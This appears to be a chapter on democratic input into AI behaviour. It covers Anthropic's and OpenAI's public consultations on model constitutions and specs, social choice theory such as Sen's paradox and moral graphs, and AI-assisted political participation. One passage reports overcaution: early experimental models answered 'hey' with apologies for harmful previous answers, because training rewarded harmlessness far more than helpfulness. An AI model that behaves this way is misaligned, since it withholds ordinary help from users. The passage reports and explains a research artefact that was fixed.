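The people who commission a consultation can ignore its result, even if nobody manipulated it. Siddarth's organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, wanted to avoid this when it began holding alignment assemblies in 2023, in which ordinary people discuss what they want from AI. The project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* argues that a few firms competing for customers can't set a public vision for the technology, and that policy moves too slowly to correct them. It describes the task as "connecting the public to power". The organisation's first partners were OpenAI and Anthropic.

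### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude partly with constitutional AI. Anthropic's employees wrote the constitution, or list of principles, that it used in 2023, drawing on documents such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write another.

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults for *Collective Constitutional AI*, to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced confused and irrelevant statements. The filter left out people who know little about AI, even though chatbots affect them too.

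Participants used Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned these into a constitution in four steps.

1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. It dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because no change to a constitution can give a model the means to report anything.
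2. Polis sorted the participants into two groups and multiplied the groups' levels of agreement to score each statement.
3. The researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them for training, so that "The AI should not do X" became "Choose the response that least does X".

The cut-off fell at a score of about 0.72. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supported was included, while one with 95 per cent support in one group and 75 per cent in the other was not. The researchers had matched the length of the company's document because they knew that training worked with a constitution of that size. The cut-off followed from that length, and nobody had decided that it was the right amount of agreement to require.

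The scoring also kept out the questions that divided people most. Some participants wanted the AI to put the common good above individual rights, while others wanted it to put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither statement passed. Users will still ask a chatbot about such conflicts, and if its constitution doesn't address them, the rest of its training will determine how it answers.

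*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, reports that the two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's version had more about objectivity and about access for disabled people, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitution.

| Test | Model with the public's constitution, compared with the other |
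|---|---|
| Language and maths | No significant difference |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by people | No significant difference |
| Stereotypes about nine kinds of social group | Less biased on all nine |
| Political leaning of its survey answers | Similar, with both closer to liberals than to conservatives |

Bias fell especially sharply for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. Huang and colleagues also noticed that the public's model tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other model refused to answer. These effects are modest, and nobody could directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. Anthropic thinks it probably made a mistake by training both models on the same prompts, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of them.

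Choices that the public never saw also mattered a good deal. Early versions of both models could respond to "hey" by apologising for their harmful previous answers, because the training data rewarded harmlessness much more than helpfulness. Anthropic fixed this by changing the balance between the two. The participants had no part in that decision, which was a value judgement as well as a technical one.

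The two organisers made all the final decisions. The trained models were experiments, but one idea did reach a product. In its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic said it had taken a principle about respecting disability rights from this research and added it to Claude's constitution.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a consultation about the Spec with roughly 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking, without reading the Spec itself.

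To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already been trained on human preference data and so may have interpreted vague passages in the way people would like.

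OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to the participants' views. In one method, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI's staff then reviewed all the proposals, weighing them against safety policy and product plans.

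LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, lists these outcomes:

| What participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted, as a clarification |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until it had done more research and product development |

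OpenAI calls a change a "clarification" if it makes the Spec's wording plainer and fits its existing principles. So on this list, OpenAI adopted what participants wanted when they already agreed with the company, but not when they wanted something its rules forbade.

The refusals can reasonably be defended, because participants judged one answer at a time, and a single political message written for a single voter looks harmless. They weren't asked to consider what might happen if somebody requested a million such messages. OpenAI makes the same point about erotica, which people rated without having to think about children's safety. But OpenAI designed the study this way, and it didn't later explain the risks to participants and ask whether they had changed their minds. It also didn't check its final proposals with them.

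The original participants had also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do), and many had written their own. A sequel, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), turned these criteria into a checklist for each of 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (men having several wives) in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to explain the Islamic context. The short version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, and includes neither of these.

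Turning a checklist into a score requires an aggregation rule. In the full version, each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at an average of 5 therefore has the same weight as one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10.

Hitzig and colleagues then had 982 people, most of them from the first study, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. A rater preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched about three quarters of the comparisons in the group's average ranking, so the group's preferences were again easier to predict than an individual's. The researchers warn that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. They released the dataset so that others could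 study these disagreements and try different ways of combining the ratings. This makes OpenAI's choices easier to criticise, but it doesn't let the participants make any of them.

One of the principles behind OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec is that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped (OpenAI, 2025). In practice, anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes, but it is one input among several.

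### Letting people into the rest of the process

Both companies consulted people about how a nearly finished model should behave. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out most of the decisions that matter. It proposes treating the whole AI system as a social choice function, another name for an aggregation rule, with people's preferences about the system as the input and the system's behavior as the output.

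This lets us ask the same questions about a chatbot that Arrow asked about voting rules. If everybody wanted the chatbot to stop doing something and the developer's procedures let it continue, those procedures would violate unanimity. If the chatbot's behaviour always followed the developer's preferences, whatever anybody else wanted, the developer would be a dictator in Arrow's sense, even if it surveyed the public.

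Bachmann and colleagues also go through the development of a typical system and look for points where people affected by it could have a say.

| Stage | What people might want to decide |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether anyone should build the system at all |
| Data | Which sources to collect from, and what to leave out |
| Labelling | Who labels the data, and how to settle conflicting labels |
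| Architecture | How to weigh explainability and environmental impact |
| Objectives | How to trade off accuracy, safety, fairness and cost |
| Use | How to adjust the system's behaviour while it is running |

They connect these stages to problems that social choice theorists have studied. One is portioning, or dividing a fixed total among competing uses. A developer faces this problem when deciding how much of a training set should come from each source. Another is epistemic voting, which treats votes as imperfect evidence about a correct answer and so suits some disagreements between labellers.

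Few people have views about model architecture. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that regulators or advocacy groups could represent the public on technical questions, and that some groups may deserve more weight at some stages than at others. They want a democratic body, such as a council of citizens advised by experts, to set those weights. Otherwise, a developer could cite technical reasons to override the public whenever it liked.

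The framework would have been useful in the Anthropic experiment, where the choice of prompts and the weight on harmlessness were decisions of this kind. It could also help an auditor describe precisely how little influence a consultation gave people. But Bachmann and colleagues say they don't propose specific institutions or test anything on real participants. A company that prefers to decide alone can accept all of their definitions without changing how it makes decisions.

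### Parties and public authorities

Politicians have a stronger reason than companies to listen to the public, because voters can remove them. Japan has gone furthest in building AI into a political party. The engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded Team Mirai there in 2025. The party won a seat in the upper house that July, and in February 2026 it won eleven seats in the lower house with almost 7 per cent of the vote.

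The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes the process. A citizen tells a chatbot about a problem, and the chatbot asks follow-up questions and drafts a policy. The party receives a summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches her experience. If enough other people back the idea, it becomes an official proposal, which the party's lawmakers may submit to parliament.

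Many of the resulting bills are small and uncontroversial, such as one to include men in vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. On divisive issues, Team Mirai takes no position, holds a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus. This avoids claiming a mandate it doesn't have, but it favours the status quo, because any sizeable minority can block action. The party also holds only eleven of the 465 seats in the lower house, so it can't pass anything without other parties.

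In South Korea, the political scientist Euiyoung Kim ran a citizens' assembly on climate policy with 50 randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district. Other citizens could send in opinions through an online platform, where AI helped them express their points clearly. The AI also sorted the submissions to show which views were widely shared and summarised them for the members, which gave people outside the assembly some influence over what the members heard. The Cooperative AI Foundation doesn't report what the assembly recommended or whether any authority acted on it.

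Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* (2026) describes a British trial that also combines a small group with a large one. Demos, a think tank, runs the €1 million project with several partners, including the council of Camden in London. It has four phases:

1. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care.
2. From these residents, the organisers randomly selected 41 to reflect the borough's population, and the group discussed adult social care in three online sessions.
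3. The organisers invited the wider public to respond to the group's ideas.
4. The smaller group would then meet again to reach its conclusions.

Going back to the public in the third phase is a useful check that most citizens' assemblies lack. But all 41 members came from people who had already chosen to answer a question about social care, so matching them to Camden's population can't correct for a lack of interest among everyone else.

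Demos also tested whether small groups could manage without a trained facilitator, since paying for one at every table limits how far deliberation can grow. Software prompted people who hadn't spoken. In each session, between 83 and 93 per cent of participants said they had opportunities to share their ideas, but there were long silences, and one participant noticed two others who "hardly said a word". Demos considers the question open. When it wrote about the trial in January 2026, the third phase was still running, so the council had no conclusions to accept or reject.

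Taiwan has a much longer record. In the mid-2010s, volunteer programmers and a government minister set up vTaiwan, a process that combined Polis with meetings between officials, companies and citizens. In its best-known case, people who disagreed about whether to welcome the taxi company Uber agreed that its drivers should be insured and properly licensed, and the government used these points in its new rules. By 2018 the organisers counted 26 cases and claimed that about 80 per cent had led to government action.

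Critics complain that the government often didn't act on the results. Jason Hsu, a legislator who helped set up vTaiwan, thought its big flaw was that officials were free to ignore it. The organisers' figure and the criticism can both be right, because "action" may mean a draft bill that never becomes law. The successes were also mostly on new subjects such as ride-hailing, where parties and ministries had fewer fixed positions.

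### A poll of people who build these tools

The Seoul and Team Mirai projects were both topics at a workshop on AI and democracy that the Cooperative AI Foundation co-hosted in Seoul on 5 July 2026. At the end, 57 participants used Polis to vote on 33 statements. They agreed most widely that the majority of today's AI tools for cooperation will fail under the incentives of real politics. They most widely rejected the prediction that by 2036 people will be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want.

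This was a small poll of people who had chosen to attend a specialist workshop, and it recorded only a prediction. The prediction is still striking because many of them build or study such tools and might have been expected to be optimistic. They also thought that AI becomes less useful when people want opposing things. Team Mirai's modest bills fit that view, as does the omission of liberty and the common good from the public's constitution.

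David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the workshop a more general reason for pessimism. He argued that governments that answer to their citizens will fall behind those that put growth first. If so, even a government that wanted to follow its citizens' advice would be at a disadvantage if it did, and so would a company that consulted the public when its rivals didn't.

### Could anyone be made to comply?

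In each of these cases, someone other than the participants had the last word.

| Case | Who could reject the result | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic | Two experimental models, and later a principle in Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Clearer wording on political content |
| Team Mirai | The party's lawmakers, then parliament | Mostly small, uncontroversial bills |
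| Seoul assembly | Public authorities | None reported |
| Camden trial | Camden Council | None by January 2026 |
| vTaiwan | Ministries and parliament | Rules for Uber, with other cases in dispute |

Participants had the most influence where the people in charge had the least to lose. Anthropic let the public's statements determine almost the whole constitution of a model that it wasn't planning to sell. OpenAI, which was consulting about a product with hundreds of millions of users, kept its restrictions. In the political cases, though, participants who feel ignored can respond at the next election. A Camden resident can vote against the council, and a Team Mirai supporter can choose another party. Someone whose advice OpenAI rejected can use another chatbot, but has no vote on who runs the company.

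This doesn't mean every consultation should be binding. Nobody elected the 1,000 people who ranked OpenAI's answers, and they hadn't heard the arguments about mass political targeting. If their preferences had become policy automatically, everyone else would have had to live with the consequences. Binding results would also attract manipulation that few people would bother with in an advisory consultation.

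Organisers can limit their discretion without giving it up. Before anyone votes, they could announce how much agreement a proposal needs, list the subjects on which they won't accept changes, and promise to answer every other proposal publicly by a fixed date. OpenAI did part of this by explaining two of its refusals, but only after seeing the results, when it could have chosen reasons to suit them.

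## Does satisfying combined preferences respect people's agency?

Suppose the town held a binding vote on which books Nina may read at home. A better voting rule wouldn't help, because the question isn't the town's to decide. Individual agency is a person's ability to form aims and act on them in matters that are theirs to decide. A group can also have agency, meaning it can form a shared aim, act on it, and revise it when members change their minds. Giving people what they all prefer doesn't always respect individual agency. Sen proved in 1970 that it can conflict with letting people decide even a very small range of private matters for themselves.

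### The prude and the book

Stanford's chapter retells Sen's example. Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of a controversial book, and there are three possible outcomes.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd wants to read it, but he would rather have Prude read it.

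Now suppose each man has the final say over whether he reads the book, and society follows any preference that both men share.

- Prude decides between reading the book and nobody reading it. He chooses nobody.
- Lewd decides between reading the book and nobody reading it. He chooses to read it.
- Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so society must prefer that too.

Each outcome now loses to another, as in a Condorcet cycle. Sen proved that no rule can work for every combination of individual preferences, respect unanimity and give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. His proof doesn't assume Arrow's independence condition, so switching to Borda doesn't help. Borda gives 3 points to Prude reading the book, 2 to nobody reading it and 1 to Lewd reading it, so it picks Prude reading the book, which Prude was supposed to be able to refuse.

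The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights limit the options a group may choose between, so they don't belong in the group's ranking of those options. Prude chooses not to read the book, Lewd chooses to read it, and the group has nothing left to vote on. Most people would accept this for books, even though both men would have preferred that Prude read it instead. The two could still get that outcome by agreeing that Prude will read the book if Lewd doesn't. Sen objected that enforcing such an agreement would mean checking that Prude was really reading, which would itself intrude on his freedom.

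Another reply is to ignore nosy preferences, the ones about other people's lives. If we count only what each man wants for himself, Prude wants not to read the book and Lewd wants to read it, so Lewd reading it is best for both and the conflict disappears. But wanting other people not to suffer deception or unfair treatment is also nosy by Stanford's definition, and few of us would want a chatbot's developer to ignore that preference. Developers would also find it hard to ignore only some nosy preferences, because an annotator who marks an answer down doesn't record whether she dislikes reading it or dislikes other people reading it. They could ask her, but they would still have to decide which matters are private, and people disagree about that, as they do about abortion.

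### Wants that depend on what is on offer

These replies take people's wants as given. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have pointed out that people adapt what they want to what they can get. A woman who grew up where girls couldn't attend university may sincerely say she doesn't want to go. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. If researchers count such preferences like any others, they will find little demand for university places and may conclude that the ban does no harm.

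AI systems can shape what people want too. Suppose an assistant could either help a user practise the piano, which would satisfy her about half the time, or draw her towards short videos until she wants little else, which would satisfy her nine times in ten. The videos are clearly better if we judge by the wants she ends up with. Judging by the wants she started with avoids that conclusion, but it would also count against a friend who taught her to love opera.

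*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers several solutions. The assistant could aim for what the user would want if she knew more. This works when she is missing a fact, but a taste for videos isn't a factual mistake. It could also combine what her past, present and future selves want, but somebody would have to decide how much weight each self gets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that we need to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate ways of changing someone's values, and that it isn't obvious how.

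Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists sometimes exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, but a list of preferences can't show which conditions to exclude. Institutions can also narrow what a group wants. When political pressure makes schools concentrate on test scores, voters and parents argue about how to raise the scores, and a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens may never appear on a ballot.

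The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse, since a government or company could use it to dismiss any inconvenient opinion. It is usually safer to widen people's options and ask again. If the woman still doesn't want to study once the university admits her, we have much less reason to doubt her preference.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat preferences as basic. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence about what someone values, and sometimes there isn't a complete set of preferences to find. Suppose Ann can't say whether she would rather be a lawyer or a musician, and she still can't when the law job pays an extra £100 a year. No pair of scores for the two careers can represent her preferences. If the scores were equal, she would be indifferent and the extra £100 would make her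 prefer law, and if they were unequal, she would have had a preference all along.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think researchers misdescribe RLHF, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, not whether they want it for themselves. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers could measure enjoyment, but it wouldn't show whether the copying was fair to the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest we might want to give copyright holders a veto on that question.

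Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards for its social role, which everyone with a stake in it would negotiate. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance, which includes admitting that it may not know what the user wants, letting her values develop without manipulating them, and refusing to harm others. It would help Ann find out more about both careers and leave the choice to her, rather than tell her which one scores higher.

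This treats people as agents much more than matching their preferences does, and rules for an assistant are probably easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome. If people don't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use standards that people would hypothetically accept, or that each party could run its own system where this does little harm to others. Relying on hypothetical agreement gives a lot of power to whoever works out what people would have accepted. And if the parties propose three different standards and vote on them, Arrow's theorem applies to that vote too.

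### Asking people what they value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect values directly. They define a value as a set of things someone pays attention to when choosing, because she considers attending to them part of living well. If she is picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, she checks whether it is open for purely practical reasons, but she considers whether it is intimate enough for a real conversation because of something she values.

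Their method builds what they call a moral graph:

1. A participant picks a difficult question for a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. GPT-4 interviews him about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its reply. If he begins with a slogan, it asks about choices he has made himself. It then summarises his value on a card. One card was about helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.
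3. GPT-4 writes stories in which somebody moves from one card's value to another's. Participants say whether that person became wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else.
4. If most of them agree, an arrow goes from the old value to the new one. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, then ranks the values.

PageRank counts indirect support. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than three others, and value D wiser than A. A has three arrows pointing to it and D has only one. But if every value starts with 1 point and passes 85 per cent of its score along its arrow, A gets 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55 and D gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02, so D ranks above A.

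The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population on age, sex and political affiliation. The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. When participants saw where their own value ended up, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. On the abortion question, the most common value among women who had faced that decision was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts.

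It is a hopeful sign, but it concerns one value on one question, and that value came up in only about 13 of the 60 relevant interviews. The stories worry me more than the sample does, because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

A story could win agreement just by being persuasive. Researchers could check for this by showing other participants stories that run in the opposite direction. PageRank makes this risk more serious, since in the example a single doubtful arrow from A to D decides the winner. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias, and they hadn't yet tested a model trained on the graph. Where people's interests conflict, they expect cycles and suggest separate models or a vote.

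### Capacity as a target

Another proposal is to increase people's capacity to pursue their goals, whatever those turn out to be. Designers of institutions and AI systems can't know what people will want in fifty years, and anyone who sets a goal for society tends to choose their own. Leaving options open lets people change their minds. The proposal also handles the case of the woman who couldn't go to university, because she lacks that option whether or not she says she wants it. In his work on welfare, Sen similarly judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be.

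The idea of capacity is harder to apply when one person's capacity reduces another's. Suppose the drummer and his neighbour might each want to drum or to sleep. With no rules, each can drum whatever the other does, but neither can be sure of sleeping. If the town bans noise, each can sleep but neither can drum. Each person has one secure option either way, so counting options doesn't show which arrangement is better. But a rule that allows drumming only until nine o'clock gives both people both options, at different hours. Thinking about capacity can therefore help a group search for a better rule.

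Some conflicts have no such solution. A landlord can only have the power to evict tenants at will if the tenants lack secure homes. Suppose one arrangement lets one person achieve any of 300 goals and 99 others only one each, while another lets all 100 people achieve two each. The first has a higher total (399 against 200) but a lower minimum, so we again have to choose a welfare function. We also have to decide which goals count, since ten new flavours of crisps shouldn't make up for losing the vote.

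People can lack options that they could only have as a group. Each student in the TikTok experiment could delete the app, but none could single-handedly choose a campus without it. An assistant that only expanded each user's individual options would not have given them that choice.

### What language models can't do for democracy

Lazar and Manuali argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) that much of democracy's value lies in how people reach decisions. Voting affirms that citizens are equals and gives them control over those who govern. Taking part is also good in itself, and meeting opponents can change what people want. A language model that predicted everyone's wishes perfectly would not provide these benefits.

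Lazar and Manuali object most strongly to letting a model settle conflicts. A resident who loses a majority vote can see how she lost, but if a model writes the compromise and estimates the support for it, nobody can inspect the process or be sure of repeating it, so she has less reason to accept defeat. They argue that people who use AI representatives, however accurate, don't practise politics or change their minds through contact with people who disagree. They also see little value in AI facilitators, because they think deliberation is short of willing voters more than of people to chair it.

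The point about transparency applies less to the Habermas Machine, where people rank the drafts themselves under a known voting rule. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics lacks proposals, and suspect that generated statements win approval because they are vague or the stakes are low. Brexit partly supports their first point, since people had suggested many intermediate arrangements that the ballot left out. But a small town without think tanks may have fewer ideas to choose from. Their worry about low stakes seems right, because nobody in these experiments stood to lose a livelihood.

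They do see a role for language models in the informal public sphere, the discussion among citizens that surrounds official decisions. Models could help people find reliable information, follow a debate in a second language, or get advice that they can't find by searching government websites. This help can strengthen agency because citizens still make the decisions. The trial of AI-guided reflection offers some support for this, since the chatbot improved discussions without steering people's views. But if someone learns everything she knows about a proposal from one model, her view of it depends heavily on what the model leaves out.

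Lazar and Manuali surveyed the research in mid-2024, so some of their complaints about inaccurate summaries may no longer hold. But their case for taking part in person doesn't depend on how accurate the models are.

### What a group can accept

A group can also limit itself to ruling options out. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach under the name "collective consent". Each person rates the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The group may then consent to any number of options, including none, and someone later chooses among those it consented to. The paper gives three reasons to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or another option is clearly better.

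Take the town's first profile, with the daytime closure D as everyone's second choice. Suppose residents reject only their last choice, except for ten of the 40 who want cars, who also reject B.

| Option | Residents who accept it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Excluded, because fewer than half accept it |
| B | 90 | Excluded, because everybody accepts D |
| C | 60 | Excluded, because the other 40 can block it |
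| D | 100 | Receives consent |

The rule that protects minorities adapts the proportional veto core. People who all reject an option can block it if

(their number) / (number who accept the option) > 1 − (share of options they all prefer to it)

For C, the left side is 40/60, or 0.67. The 40 residents all prefer the other three options to C, so the right side is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Since 0.67 is larger, they can block C. Even if everybody else accepted C, 21 residents who ranked it last would be enough to block it.

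Dong and colleagues tested several rules on data that included 319 sets of chatbot answers from OpenAI's CoVal study, whose participants could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of the 319 sets, a simple majority test allowed an answer that a minority could have blocked under the basic, proportional version of the veto. In 52 sets, that version of the veto allowed an answer that fewer than half of the participants accepted. The formula above avoided both problems.

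The veto also has weaknesses. It depends on the list of options, so if somebody replaced C with six slightly different versions, the 40 residents could no longer veto the version they disliked least. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly. If everybody accepted both B and D, one resident who wanted D could remove B by falsely rejecting it. The veto doesn't protect private choices. If the other 99 residents accept an option, a lone objector can't block it unless the list has at least 100 options, so Nina would still need a right to choose her own books.

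### When is a decision the group's own?

A group can also accept an option without forming an aim. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it has aims and beliefs and can act on them. A town council can be an agent in this sense because it makes commitments and acts on them the following year, while passengers on a railway platform are not, even if they all want the same train.

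To do this, a group has to keep its decisions consistent, but majority votes on separate questions can contradict each other, as they did for the three judges. List and Pettit describe one remedy, in which members take a provisional vote, check it against their earlier decisions, and reconsider if the two conflict. A language model could help by pointing out contradictions and leaving members to decide which commitment to give up.

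Now suppose an AI suggests the daytime closure, nobody argues for it, and all 100 residents approve. The plan can still be theirs even though none of them wrote it. People sign contracts that lawyers drafted, and parliaments pass bills that civil servants wrote. It matters more whether the residents understood the plan, could have changed it, and can use it afterwards.

The Habermas Machine's groups came partway to sharing an aim, since members criticised and ranked the drafts, but they never had to act on a statement together. On Habermolt, agents can settle on a statement that their users haven't read, and it is hard to see how that could be the users' shared aim. Lazar and Manuali would want people to reach their aims by engaging with one another, and Volpe's objection to optimising for consensus supports this view. Requiring such engagement seems excessive for a decision about a car park,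 but more reasonable for a constitution, which people will have to interpret for decades.

Residents will find out whether the plan is theirs when something unexpected happens, such as a delivery van arriving at noon or the car park losing money. If they can say why they closed the street, they can decide whether to make an exception or change the plan. If they have to ask the AI what the plan was for, they approved its wording without yet forming an aim of their own.
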